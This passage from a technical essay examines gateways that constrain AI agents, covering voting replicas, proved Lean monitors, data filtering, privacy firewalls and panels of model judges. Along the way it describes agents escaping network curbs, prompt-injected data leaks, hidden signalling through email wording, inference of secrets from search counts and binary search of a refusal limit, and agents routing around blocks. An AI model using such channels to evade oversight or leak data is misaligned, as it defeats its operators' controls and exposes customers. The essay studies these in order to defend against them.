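Every copy of a program also has the same ordinary bugs. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a missing check that let any user, even one with read-only access, reach LiteLLM's administrative functions and take over the gateway. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, report a second flaw, in the code that verifies users' keys. LiteLLM's developer has fixed both, but an attacker could have used the same request against every replica running an affected version.

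### Paths around the gateway

A vote covers only the messages that reach the gateway. Several incidents in 2026 showed that advanced agents can reach outside systems despite restrictions on their network access:

- OpenAI (2026) concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Anthropic's models breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
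- In September, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during training, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

An attacker who gets a shop's agent to bypass the gateway gains little against a payment tool that rejects refunds without enough signatures from the gateway's replicas, but other systems on the Internet respond to the agent without checking for those signatures. Voting among replicas therefore protects only the systems that check the votes. To protect other systems from its agent, the shop has to block the agent's network routes around the gateway and confirm that they stay blocked.

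### Does different software fail independently?

Replicas can fail on the same input even when each runs different software to avoid common-mode faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) report the best-known test of this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of those inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about a tenth as many inputs with multiple failures.

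Diversity still helped, since by the experiment's counts a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The experiment also used random inputs, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which several programs fail together.

Diversity in operating systems looks more promising. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) compared about 15 years of recorded flaws in 11 operating systems. More than half of the 55 possible pairs shared at most one flaw in the operating system itself that an attacker could exploit over a network. These counts include only reported flaws, and they don't cover other shared weaknesses, such as a stolen password that works on both systems.

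The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of flaw. Many flaws in an operating system are slips in a particular piece of code, which another team is unlikely to repeat in the same place. The students all worked on the same problem and tended to make mistakes where it was hard. A gateway can have both kinds of flaw. Running different operating systems should protect against the slips, but not against mistakes in a part of the job that every programmer finds difficult.

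Translating tool calls into web requests seems to be one of those parts. Guan cites tests of four separately developed gateways: Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla. Their programming languages and web software differed, yet all four let a tool's arguments change parts of the request that the arguments should not have reached. An operator seeking diversity would combine gateways like these, though four cases don't show how often this happens.

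Language models could write the different versions cheaply, but the versions might not differ enough. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These were answers to test questions, and errors in code may behave differently, but it would be unwise to assume that three models writing the same gateway will make unrelated mistakes. Similarly, NOMOS's majority vote over five translations by one model removes occasional errors but keeps any misreading that the model makes most of the time.

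Software diversity can also block legitimate actions, because replicas that read messages with different software may disagree about an unusual but valid refund. In a three-machine gateway, the refund then fails if the third machine is compromised and withholds its vote.

### Proving the policy engine correct

Another approach is to write one policy engine and prove that it has certain properties. Developers do this with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof can replace the complete testing that Anderson wanted, because it covers all possible inputs. Agenra and Tether both use the proof assistant Lean.

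#### Agenra and limited permissions

Agenra's Lean core checks every call before the tool runs. The call must fit two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, and each permission limits how often the agent can use it. The core counts a use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so an agent cannot get a second attempt by claiming that the first failed.

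Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no call gets through unless both lists allow it and that no permission exceeds its limit. If a rule requires an argument to come from a particular earlier step, the argument comes from that step in every approved call. An approval for one exact call can be used at most once.

They also study what happens when someone edits the permissions. Widening a permission can block legitimate work and allow something forbidden. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A again (perhaps after someone has recreated it), which the old rules did not allow.

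Agenra can certify that an edit to the rules keeps every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. In a test on 51 edits written for the purpose, it certified all 21 that kept the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certificate does not mean the new rules are safe, though. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two keeps every old sequence but also permits a second email.

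The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, that every relevant call passes through the monitor, and that the labels and descriptions of tools are accurate. Nobody has proved the correctness of the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools.

The experiments with live agents do not show that the proofs made the agents safer. In one set of attacks, an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen sent the private report without permission in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and the researchers' hand-written check each reduced that to zero. The hand-written check also rejected the five replayed calls that Agenra's first policy let through, because it used better rules, which mattered more for those calls than the proofs did.

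The shop could not use Agenra for its daily limit without changes. Agenra's limits count uses within one task, but the shop needs to add up dollars across all its customers' cases. The shop could approximate its limit by treating the whole day as one task and allowing five refunds of up to $100 each, but then a refund for the $450 coffee machine would need separate approval.

#### Tether and shell commands

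Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address agents that run commands on a computer. The text of a command often does not reveal what the command will do, since it may start a script that does something else. Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates the record into a few basic actions, such as copying or uploading a file.
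3. A monitor written in Lean checks those actions against the policy.
4. If the monitor allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

The monitor keeps a sensitivity label for every file. In the paper's example, the monitor allows an agent to upload a harmless status report. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The monitor blocks the second upload because the inventory's label moved with the copy.

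For the policy they tested, Sistla and colleagues prove seven properties that hold for allowed action sequences of any length. One is that data labeled Secret never leaves the local machines. They used a language model to help write the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects faulty proofs regardless of their source.

The weak point is the translation in step 2. The proofs start from the translated actions, so they offer no protection if Tether misses something a command did. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent told to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give a file more than one name.

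On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A model judge, the auto mode of the coding tool Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the judge Tether's policy to read, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could follow every action, so it excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but cannot yet track in detail. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, which probably inflated the results. No monitor of this kind can catch certain attacks, such as a harmful change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the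 other require a person or a model to judge what the content means.

### Voting and proof, fault by fault

| Fault | Voting replicas | Proved policy engine | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine crashes | Keep working if enough votes remain | No help | A spare machine |
| An attacker controls one machine | Still enforce the rules | No help, since the attacker can replace the engine | Fast recovery |
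| A bug in the checking code | Help only if the code differs between replicas | Rules out violations of the proved properties | Testing |
| A missing or wrong rule | No help | Finds it only if it breaks a property someone thought to state | Replaying real cases |
| The gateway and the tool read a call differently | No help | No help unless the proof covers the code that reads messages | Forwarding a rewritten message |
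| A false directory entry or a dishonest tool | No help | No help, since the proof assumes both are sound | A second source, or a check behind the tool |
| A malicious software release | Help only if some replicas have not installed it | No help, since the proof covers the original code | Staggered updates |
| A path around the gateway | No help | No help, since the proof assumes there is none | Closed network routes, no credentials for the agent |

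The two remedies cover different faults and would work well together. Voting replicas need matching verdicts, and Agenra's core provides them because each call and result leads to exactly one next decision and state. Agenra needs calls to arrive one at a time, which replicas achieve by agreeing on an order. They would also have to agree on the order of tool results, because a result can change what the agent may do next.

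If every replica ran the same proved core, the operator could diversify only the parts without proofs, such as the operating system, the code that reads messages and the code that runs the tools. Agenra already has a second version of its checks, written in Python, which the researchers use to cross-check the Lean core. A gateway could run the Python version on some replicas and the Lean core on the rest. But the same team wrote both versions, so both could easily contain the same misunderstanding of how a rule should work.

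## Can a gateway control what an agent writes and discloses?

A voting gateway with a proved policy engine can stop every refund above the shop's limit. The shop also wants to forbid its agent to tell one customer about another's order. That rule is much harder to enforce, because whether an email breaks it depends on what the sentences mean and what the reader already knows.

### Where customer data can leak

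While the agent handles the broken coffee machine, customer data moves three times. The order lookup returns a record to the agent, and the agent sends a refund call to the payment service and then emails the customer. The email is also a tool call, but its body is prose for a person to read.

| Message | What a rule can decide | What a rule cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Order record returned to the agent | Which orders and fields the agent receives | What the agent can work out from the remaining fields |
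| Refund call to the payment service | Which fields the service may receive, and whether the order number came from this customer's case | Whether the free-text reason mentions something private |
| Email to the customer | Who receives it, and whether the agent had read another customer's order | Whether a sentence reveals a fact about that order |

Suppose the agent writes, "Someone on your street had the same problem last week." The sentence reveals something about another customer but contains no name, address or order number, so a search for those values finds nothing. A provenance rule would stop it, but would also block many harmless emails, so it is better to keep the agent from seeing the other customer's order.

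### Filtering what the agent receives

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that can block or change an agent's tool calls and their results. They call this Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement because the rules sit outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot read or edit them. They work at Redpanda Data, a software company that uses a fuller version in production.

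If the shop's agent asked for last week's orders, the process would run like this:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, so the agent cannot pose as another one with wider permissions.
2. A connector, a program written for the particular tool, translates the call into the operations, records and fields that the rules refer to.
3. The gateway permits the call, denies it, or holds it for an outside decision such as a manager's approval.
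4. If it permits the call, it narrows the request. It might add the condition "only this customer's orders" and cap the number of records.
5. The tool runs the narrowed request.
6. The gateway drops any records that the agent may not see, removes forbidden fields and masks sensitive values. It can also search the remaining text for patterns that look like passwords.
7. The agent receives what is left.

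The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may receive, and the person who builds a particular agent can add restrictions. If the owner allows the item, price and address, and the builder allows the item, price and delivery date, the agent gets only the item and price. If their caps on the number of records differ, the lower one applies.

Millstone and colleagues prove three properties of this scheme. The order of the rules makes no difference, an added restriction never gives the agent more, and the builder's rules never exceed the owner's. The proofs are short because the gateway combines restrictions in ways that can only narrow the result. It joins search conditions with "and", takes the lowest cap and keeps only the fields that appear on every list. The property about added restrictions does not apply to new rules that grant permission or to masks that search free text for patterns.

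The proofs also assume that every call passes through the gateway and that the connector describes the tool correctly. The second assumption takes work to satisfy because few tools declare what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers described the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write a description and keep it up to date.

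#### The test on four models

The researchers tested the system on 71 tasks with imitations of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which manages support requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that kept rephrasing its requests. Including several further variants, the experiment had 3,621 trials.

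| Outcome | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt and the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Any of the above | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The answer revealed a protected fact, according to a model judge | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
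| The agent did what the user asked, according to the judge | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed allowed work without a disclosure or forbidden change | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the agents disclose less in their answers but hardly reduced the data they received, whereas the gateway reduced that data too. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, the gateway lowered the overall failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

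The drop in completed requests is harder to interpret. The rules denied or held the operation in 12 of the 71 tasks, and the judge counted none of those as complete. Agents completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway altered the request or the result. Only five tasks passed through unchanged, so the test is weak evidence of how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

A separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much each kind of filtering adds. Rules about whole records prevented all the measured failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised that to 69.4%, and masking values and limiting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%. Searching the remaining text for secrets raised it to 100%. The 100% figure applies to the secrets in these tasks, but a password in an unexpected format could still get through.

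In 65 of the test's trials, the imitation search tool mishandled a query that combined the agent's conditions with the gateway's and returned more than it should have. Excluding every trial with a search error barely changed the main result, but a real tool with the same flaw would undermine the proofs.

### What removing a field does not hide

Four answers in the 1,065 trials with the full gateway contained a person's exact email address, which the agent had never received. The agents guessed the address from the person's name and the organization's usual format, sometimes while explaining why they couldn't disclose it.

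In another trial, the gateway removed email addresses from every result but let the agent search by them. The agent asked how many records had an address containing "@partner" and learned that there were two. Searches for "yara" and "singh" each found one. These counts revealed most of an address.

Preventing this would require noninterference, which means that changing a secret never changes what an observer sees. A test for it would run the system twice with the same requests but different secrets. If Yara Singh's hidden address were different in the second run, the search for "yara" might return zero instead of one, so the system fails the test. The address was absent from both sets of results, so removing a field from the results does not establish noninterference. This fits Schneider's finding about monitors, because noninterference compares two runs and a gateway observes only one.

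The guessed addresses are a different problem, although Millstone and colleagues discuss the two together. If the hidden address changed but the name and the usual format stayed the same, the agent would probably make the same guess. Its answer did not depend on the secret, so a system with perfect noninterference could still produce it. The only remedy is to hide the clues as well, which here would mean hiding people's names.

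The counts are easier to deal with. The gateway could forbid the agent to search on hidden fields while still using those fields in its own conditions. It could also round the counts, refuse to answer when very few records match, or limit the number of searches. Millstone and colleagues suggested measures like these but did not test them.

### Data that the agent may read but not pass on

Some data has to reach the agent. The shop's agent may need a customer's phone number to arrange a return, but the payment service does not need it. The gateway therefore has to check where each value goes.

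In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect such limits. They gave a model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked it to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The prompt also contained a memo, supposedly from an attacker, claiming the call had to include these details. The researchers varied how insistent the memo was and how clearly the prompt prohibited sharing the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations once on two DeepSeek and three Claude models.

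In 60 of the 120 sessions, the model copied at least one protected value into the call. Of the 90 sessions whose prompts contained a visible prohibition, 40 leaked. The strictest wording, which put the privacy rule above any memo, reduced the leaks to 8 in 30 sessions. All eight came from the Claude models. Models that leaked copied an average of 3.25 of the profile's four values.

The experiment used one task and no real recipient, so the rates cannot be applied to other agents. It does show that reading an agent's explanations is a poor way to catch leaks, so a gateway has to inspect each tool call's arguments. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never acknowledged in their responses that they were making an exception to the rules.

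Dong and colleagues built a monitor that controls what an agent discloses through tool calls. Each protected value carries a record of its source and of the purposes, destinations and fields for which the agent may use it. Before a tool runs, the monitor checks every argument for protected values and blocks the call if the record doesn't allow that use. It can also detect a value derived from a protected one if someone registered the conversion in advance. For example, if a registered conversion puts a customer with an income of $175,000 in the "premium" tier, the monitor can block a marketing call that contains the word "premium".

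On 12 recorded sessions, the monitor blocked every call that copied the whole profile. In a second check on the same sessions, it blocked nine forbidden uses of a person's occupation and allowed three permitted ones. These checks show that the code works as intended, but they do not measure how it would perform with a live agent. The monitor misses paraphrases, so it would catch the exact income but not "earns well into six figures".

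#### Testing for hidden influence

A protected value can also affect a call without appearing in it. To test for this, the researchers changed only the income, to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, and compared the resulting calls. All 120 pairs with the same income differed, mostly in wording and in a field for the review status, so the differences in 58 of the 60 pairs with different incomes are not by themselves evidence of a leak.

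A noninterference test on a language model therefore has to compare many runs to check whether the secret changes how often each output occurs. The product tier, the field most likely to depend on income, was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the researchers allowed the model to choose a tier by income, it did so correctly every time, so the test could have detected an influence on that field. The test found none, but it covered only two models and a few fields.

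### The privacy firewall

Replication can make data easier to steal. If three replicas filter the shop's order records, each has to read them. An attacker who controls one replica can't approve a refund alone but can copy every record that passes through it. With the same 5% risk per replica as before, the chance of a leak is 14.3%, the same as the chance of a forbidden refund with load-balanced copies.

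*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) presents a privacy firewall, the closest fault-tolerant precedent for controlling what a system discloses. It protects a replicated service, such as a file server, in which one group of machines puts requests in order and a separate group processes them. The firewall is a grid of filters between the two groups.

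Let g be the number of faulty servers that the design must tolerate, and h the number of faulty filters. The service needs 2g+1 servers and h+1 rows of filters, with h+1 filters in each row. For g = h = 1, that makes three servers and two rows of two filters. A request passes through as follows:

1. The client encrypts the request so that only the servers can read it. The ordering machines give it a number.
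2. The filters pass the request up to the servers.
3. Each server processes the request and returns an encrypted reply with its share of a threshold signature.
4. A filter in the top row waits for matching replies from g+1 servers, here two, and combines their shares into one signature.
5. The filters in each lower row verify the signature and pass the reply down toward the client.

With h+1 rows and at most h faulty filters, at least one row contains no faulty filter. Each filter is physically connected only to the rows directly above and below it, so everything the servers send must cross that row. If a compromised server adds stolen data to its reply, that row blocks the reply because it doesn't match the others. Every row also has at least one working filter, so correct replies still reach the client.

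The design removes choices that a compromised machine could use to send a hidden signal. For example, the reply carries a single threshold signature, which looks the same whichever servers contributed. With a list of signatures, the selection of servers could convey information. The ordering machines also supply any time or random number that a request needs, so the servers don't need to choose their own.

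A compromised filter can still signal by sending a reply slightly early or late, changing the order of replies, or sending extra copies. Yin and colleagues describe a variant that controls when replies leave and closes these channels, provided that the machines and network always meet their deadlines.

The added time would hardly affect an agent. With threshold signatures, trivial requests took about 18 to 20 milliseconds on the computers of the time, and the filters added a few milliseconds more. On a file-server benchmark, the full system was 16% slower than an earlier replicated design.

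The firewall guarantees only that a correct server could have sent each reply. It does not check whether the reply should be secret, and its filters cannot read it. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a correctly running agent can still obey a prompt injection. If the shop ran three copies of its agent and all three read the same malicious delivery note, they might all disclose the same data, and the filters would let it through.

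### Three correct agents, three different emails

The privacy firewall works only if correct servers produce identical replies, which copies of a language model rarely do. One copy might write "Your $450 refund is on its way" and another "We've refunded your $450", so a firewall that waited for two matching emails would usually send nothing. In Dong and colleagues' income test, repeated runs of the same model on the same input never produced two identical calls.

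The gateway could instead accept any email that means the same thing, but then a compromised copy could use its choice of wording as a code. With four acceptable greetings and four closings, the copy can choose from 16 versions, so each email can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits of hidden information. Four emails can carry 16 bits, more than the 13.3 needed to encode the last four digits of a customer's payment card. Every email would look normal and contain only true statements about the refund.

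Replicated services had this problem long before language models. Correct replicas can give different results when a program depends on the time or a random number. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) describes several ways to handle this.

**The Sieve protocol drops an operation when too few replicas get the same result.** Every replica runs the operation provisionally and sends a short fingerprint of its result to a leader, which collects 2f+1 fingerprints. If at least f+1 match, all the replicas adopt that result. Otherwise, they drop the operation. This works for programs that are occasionally unpredictable, such as an order lookup that sometimes returns records in a different sequence, but not for programs that are random by design, so it can't be used for free text.

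**A leader can choose the result and the other replicas can check it.** The leader runs the operation and sends its result with evidence that the result is valid. For a program that uses random numbers, the evidence can be the numbers, so the other replicas can repeat the calculation. This method suits a wider range of programs. Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source blockchain platform, implemented Sieve first but had switched to a leader-based design by November 2016.

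A language model uses random numbers to pick its words, so in principle the other replicas could repeat the leader's run with the same numbers and check every word. They would need the same model and input, and their arithmetic would have to match exactly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira et al., 2026) lists limited numerical precision among the reasons that models give different outputs for identical inputs. A shop that rents its model from another company probably could not arrange such a rerun. Every replica would also have to use the same model, so they would all share its weaknesses.

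**A gateway can stop its leader from choosing the random numbers.** Even with exact reruns, a compromised leader could try many random numbers until one produced the wording it wanted. The protocol Mastercrypt prevents this with a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and a label into a number that looks random, along with a proof that no other number was possible. If the label comes from the order number, the leader can't influence the result. Together with exact reruns, this would stop the leader from sending signals through wording, although it could still send one by refusing to answer. Cachin and colleagues' paper doesn't test the idea on language models.

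**The replicas can each hold a share of a secret key.** In threshold encryption, anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but decrypting it takes key shares from f+1 replicas. Threshold signatures apply the same idea to approvals. Both carry over easily to agents because they don't depend on how a model behaves. The shop could encrypt customers' addresses and have the replicas decrypt one only after approving the call that needs it. A single compromised replica then couldn't read every stored address, though it might see the ones that the gateway released.

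He and Yu (2026), in *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, propose changing what replicas vote on. In their example, two agents respond to a full disk. One deletes temporary files and the other clears a cache, and both actions may be fine. The system would ask independent checkers whether each action is acceptable, instead of requiring the actions to be identical. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. For emails, this approach would allow harmless variation but would not stop the hidden code, because all 16 wordings are acceptable.

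### Votes among model judges

A model judge can take an email's meaning into account. The shop could use one to check whether a draft reveals anything about another customer, and it could run several so that no single judge decides. But unlike replicas that apply fixed rules, model judges can reach different verdicts even when they are all working correctly.

Millstone and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 judge the same 3,618 trials. The two models agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an answer disclosed protected information, but most answers plainly did not. The published figures imply that at least one judge found a disclosure in about 470 trials and that both did in only about 270. In the trial with the row counts, one judge found that the agent had disclosed a protected fact, while the other found only that it had revealed that protected data existed. No person checked which judge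 was right.

To calculate the effect on voting, suppose each honest judge blocks 5% of harmless emails and passes 10% of harmful ones, and that these errors are independent. Suppose also that a compromised judge always votes the wrong way.

| Judges | Approvals needed | Harmless emails blocked | Harmful emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest | 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Three honest | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
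| Two honest, one compromised | 2 | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| Two honest, one compromised | 3 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Four honest, one compromised | 3 | 1.4% | 5.2% |

With three honest judges, voting improves both error rates. If one is compromised, the panel does worse than a single honest judge, because the attacker already has one of the two approvals needed and only needs one honest judge to make a mistake. With fixed rules, the same panel would pass no forbidden messages. An attacker who can rewrite the email and try again ten times has an 88% chance of getting a version approved, so the shop would also have to limit retries.

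Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Patel and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr calculate that five models that each err 5% of the time would reach the wrong majority verdict about 0.1% of the time. They assume independence and justify it by giving each run different random settings. Those settings change how a model samples its answer, but not its training. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes.

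Patel and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to cause errors. At the shop, an attacker may have influenced the email that the judges read. If the attacker finds wording that misleads one judge, every other judge running the same model is likely to make the same mistake.

#### Letting the judges discuss

The judges could also talk until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of agents can agree on a number when they have no reason to prefer any particular one. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers.

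Only 41.6% of the 600 runs in which every agent was honest ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. With the larger of the two models, mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding malicious agents made agreement even less common. Groups that failed usually ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number. In a gateway that fails closed, such timeouts would stop harmless emails from being sent.

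Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models, and Qwen3-14B succeeded far more often than Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%). Today's leading models might do much better, and agreeing on a number is a different task from judging an email. Still, a gateway can avoid the risk by having each judge vote separately and using ordinary code to count the votes.

### Writing emails that fixed rules can check

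A gateway's replicas can all apply fixed rules to the same draft from an agent, without having to write anything themselves. They can then vote on the recipient, the sources of the data and the exact text that the mail service may send. Voting cannot establish that the text reveals nothing it should not.

The shop can avoid much of this problem by having the agent write less. For a routine refund, the agent could call `send_refund_notice` with only an order number. Fixed code would look up the amount and the customer's address and fill in a standard email. Every correct replica would approve the same message, and the agent would have no wording to choose. If the agent could pick among four standard emails, it could still send 2 bits of information through its choice, but the rules can often determine which one to send.

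Standard emails cannot answer every question, such as whether the replacement machine fits under a low shelf. For such replies, the shop can start each case with an empty context and let the agent read only that customer's orders, without internal staff notes. The agent can still write something wrong or rude, but it has far less to disclose about anyone else.

A model judge can add some protection if it can block an email but cannot override the fixed rules. A mistaken or compromised judge can then delay a reply but cannot release one that the rules forbid.

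## How does enforcement change when the protected party is a model and not fixed software?

The CRUTIAL gateway protected controllers that ran the same program for years. If the shop put its agent behind the same gateway, the replicas would still vote, and no single machine could approve a forbidden call. But the rules would achieve less, because a model reacts to messages and refusals in ways that no programmer chose.

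### Work that nobody can list

An engineer can list the commands that a generator's controller needs, with the safe range and permitted senders for each. The gateway can then block everything else without interrupting the generator. A blocked command probably comes from an intruder or a misconfigured machine, so it also serves as a useful alarm.

The shop can list its agent's tools, but not the tasks customers will bring. One customer wants a refund, another wants half an order sent to a neighbor, and a third has paid twice and doesn't know for which order. Rules that allow only the expected combinations of calls will block some of this work, but rules loose enough to allow all of it will also allow some harm.

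Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a strict policy and a looser one on five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. They wrote the gateway's rules and the program that applies them in Lean. The strict policy let agents read public data and the customer's own records but change nothing. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where harmless tasks require no changes, the completion rate did not fall.

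The looser policy had 45 rules for the 43 tools in τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. Without the gateway, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With it, they made none, and task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules covered only the parts of the companies' policies that a gateway can check on a tool call. A model judge still found violations of the full policies in 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the gateway. These rates are approximate because the judge was the largest of the five models and also graded its own conversations.

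The gateway blocked 1,702 calls in its runs on the customer-service tasks. Many were mistakes, such as the 338 attempts to change something before the customer had confirmed it. Telecom agents also often called tools that only the customer could use. An operator who treated every blocked call as a sign of intrusion, as one might with a controller running fixed software, would mostly be investigating false alarms.

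### Text that acts as a command

A controller treats a number in the voltage field as a voltage. A malformed message may exploit a bug in the controller's software, but the manufacturer can fix the bug. A gateway that removes forbidden commands therefore removes most of the danger from incoming traffic.

Unlike fixed software, a model can act on any text it reads as a command. A gateway cannot recognize every wording of an injected instruction, and it cannot block all untrusted text, because the agent's job is to answer customers' emails.

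Some systems mark untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, a method called spotlighting. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that the marks alone guarantee nothing. For any reversible marking, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text exactly as an unprotected model reacts to the original. Spotlighting is therefore only as reliable as the particular model is at ignoring instructions in marked text. Dongol also cites an experiment in which attackers got past twelve published defenses, including spotlighting, by adapting to each one.

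A gateway can keep instructions out of data more reliably when the data has a fixed format. For example, if the gateway accepts only a valid date in the delivery-date field, nobody can put an instruction there, as they could in a free-text delivery note.

Enforcement therefore relies mostly on checking outgoing calls. Like Podala Narasimha, Palumbo and colleagues assume that the agent may attempt any action. Their gateway only has to determine whether staff approved the refund, not whether a false approval in a delivery note misled the model.

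### What an agent does after a refusal

Programmers decide in advance how fixed software handles a refusal from the gateway. The software may stop, raise an alarm or retry a set number of times, and an engineer can find out which by reading the code. A model generates its response each time, and details that should not matter can change that response.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied what models do when a tool call times out. Retrying can duplicate an action unless the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognize a repeated request. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an unnecessary extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The wording would not have affected a fixed retry rule. Two other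 GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The tasks were synthetic and involved timeouts, not refusals.

Yu and colleagues describe a failed retry in NOMOS. A customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of badly formatted data. The agent tried again without telling the customer, and NOMOS blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then said that an automated policy gate had blocked the booking and transferred the customer to a person. The refusal was sensible, since a silent retry may differ from what the customer approved, but the agent could have asked for a new confirmation.

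A blocked model may also look for another route to the same goal. Operators often want this, as when FORGE's agents responded to a block by requesting approval. But if the gateway refuses a refund, the shop's agent might issue a gift voucher for the same amount. An operator can inspect fixed software to see which routes it uses, but the rules for an agent have to cover every tool that can produce the same effect, so the shop should count vouchers and refunds toward the same daily total.

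#### Explaining the refusal

Explaining a refusal can help the agent find an acceptable alternative. Sankar and colleagues compared telling agents only that a call had not run with telling them which rule it broke and suggesting a remedy. With explanations, the agents repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered 48 actions after a refusal, up from 34. Task completion rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. The agents attempted each task only once in each setting, so chance may account for some of these differences.

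*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that also tells the agent which data to use in the corrected call. In its example, a prompt injection leads an agent to disclose the wrong patient's social security number. The system replies that the agent may expose only the requested patient's number, and the agent writes a new response from that patient's record.

The gateway could work out the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues built a program that searches for a similar call and proves that the rules allow it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40. On recorded refusals, it found an acceptable correction for 88 of the 252 calls that failed because of a wrong value, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. The gateway does not yet use the program on live calls. If it did, the corrections would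 help an honest agent finish its work, but a hijacked agent could also learn from them exactly how much it could still spend.

### What a refusal reveals

Even a bare yes or no gives something away. Suppose the shop has a secret limit for each refund, somewhere between $1 and $1,024 in whole dollars, and the gateway approves any request up to the limit. A request for $513 splits the possibilities in half. If the gateway approves it, the limit is between $513 and $1,024, and if it refuses, the limit is between $1 and $512. Either way, 512 possibilities remain. Each further request can halve them again:

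1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Ten answers are always enough, because k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the limit were $500, the ten requests would be for $513, $257, $385, $449, $481, $497, $505, $501, $499 and $500.

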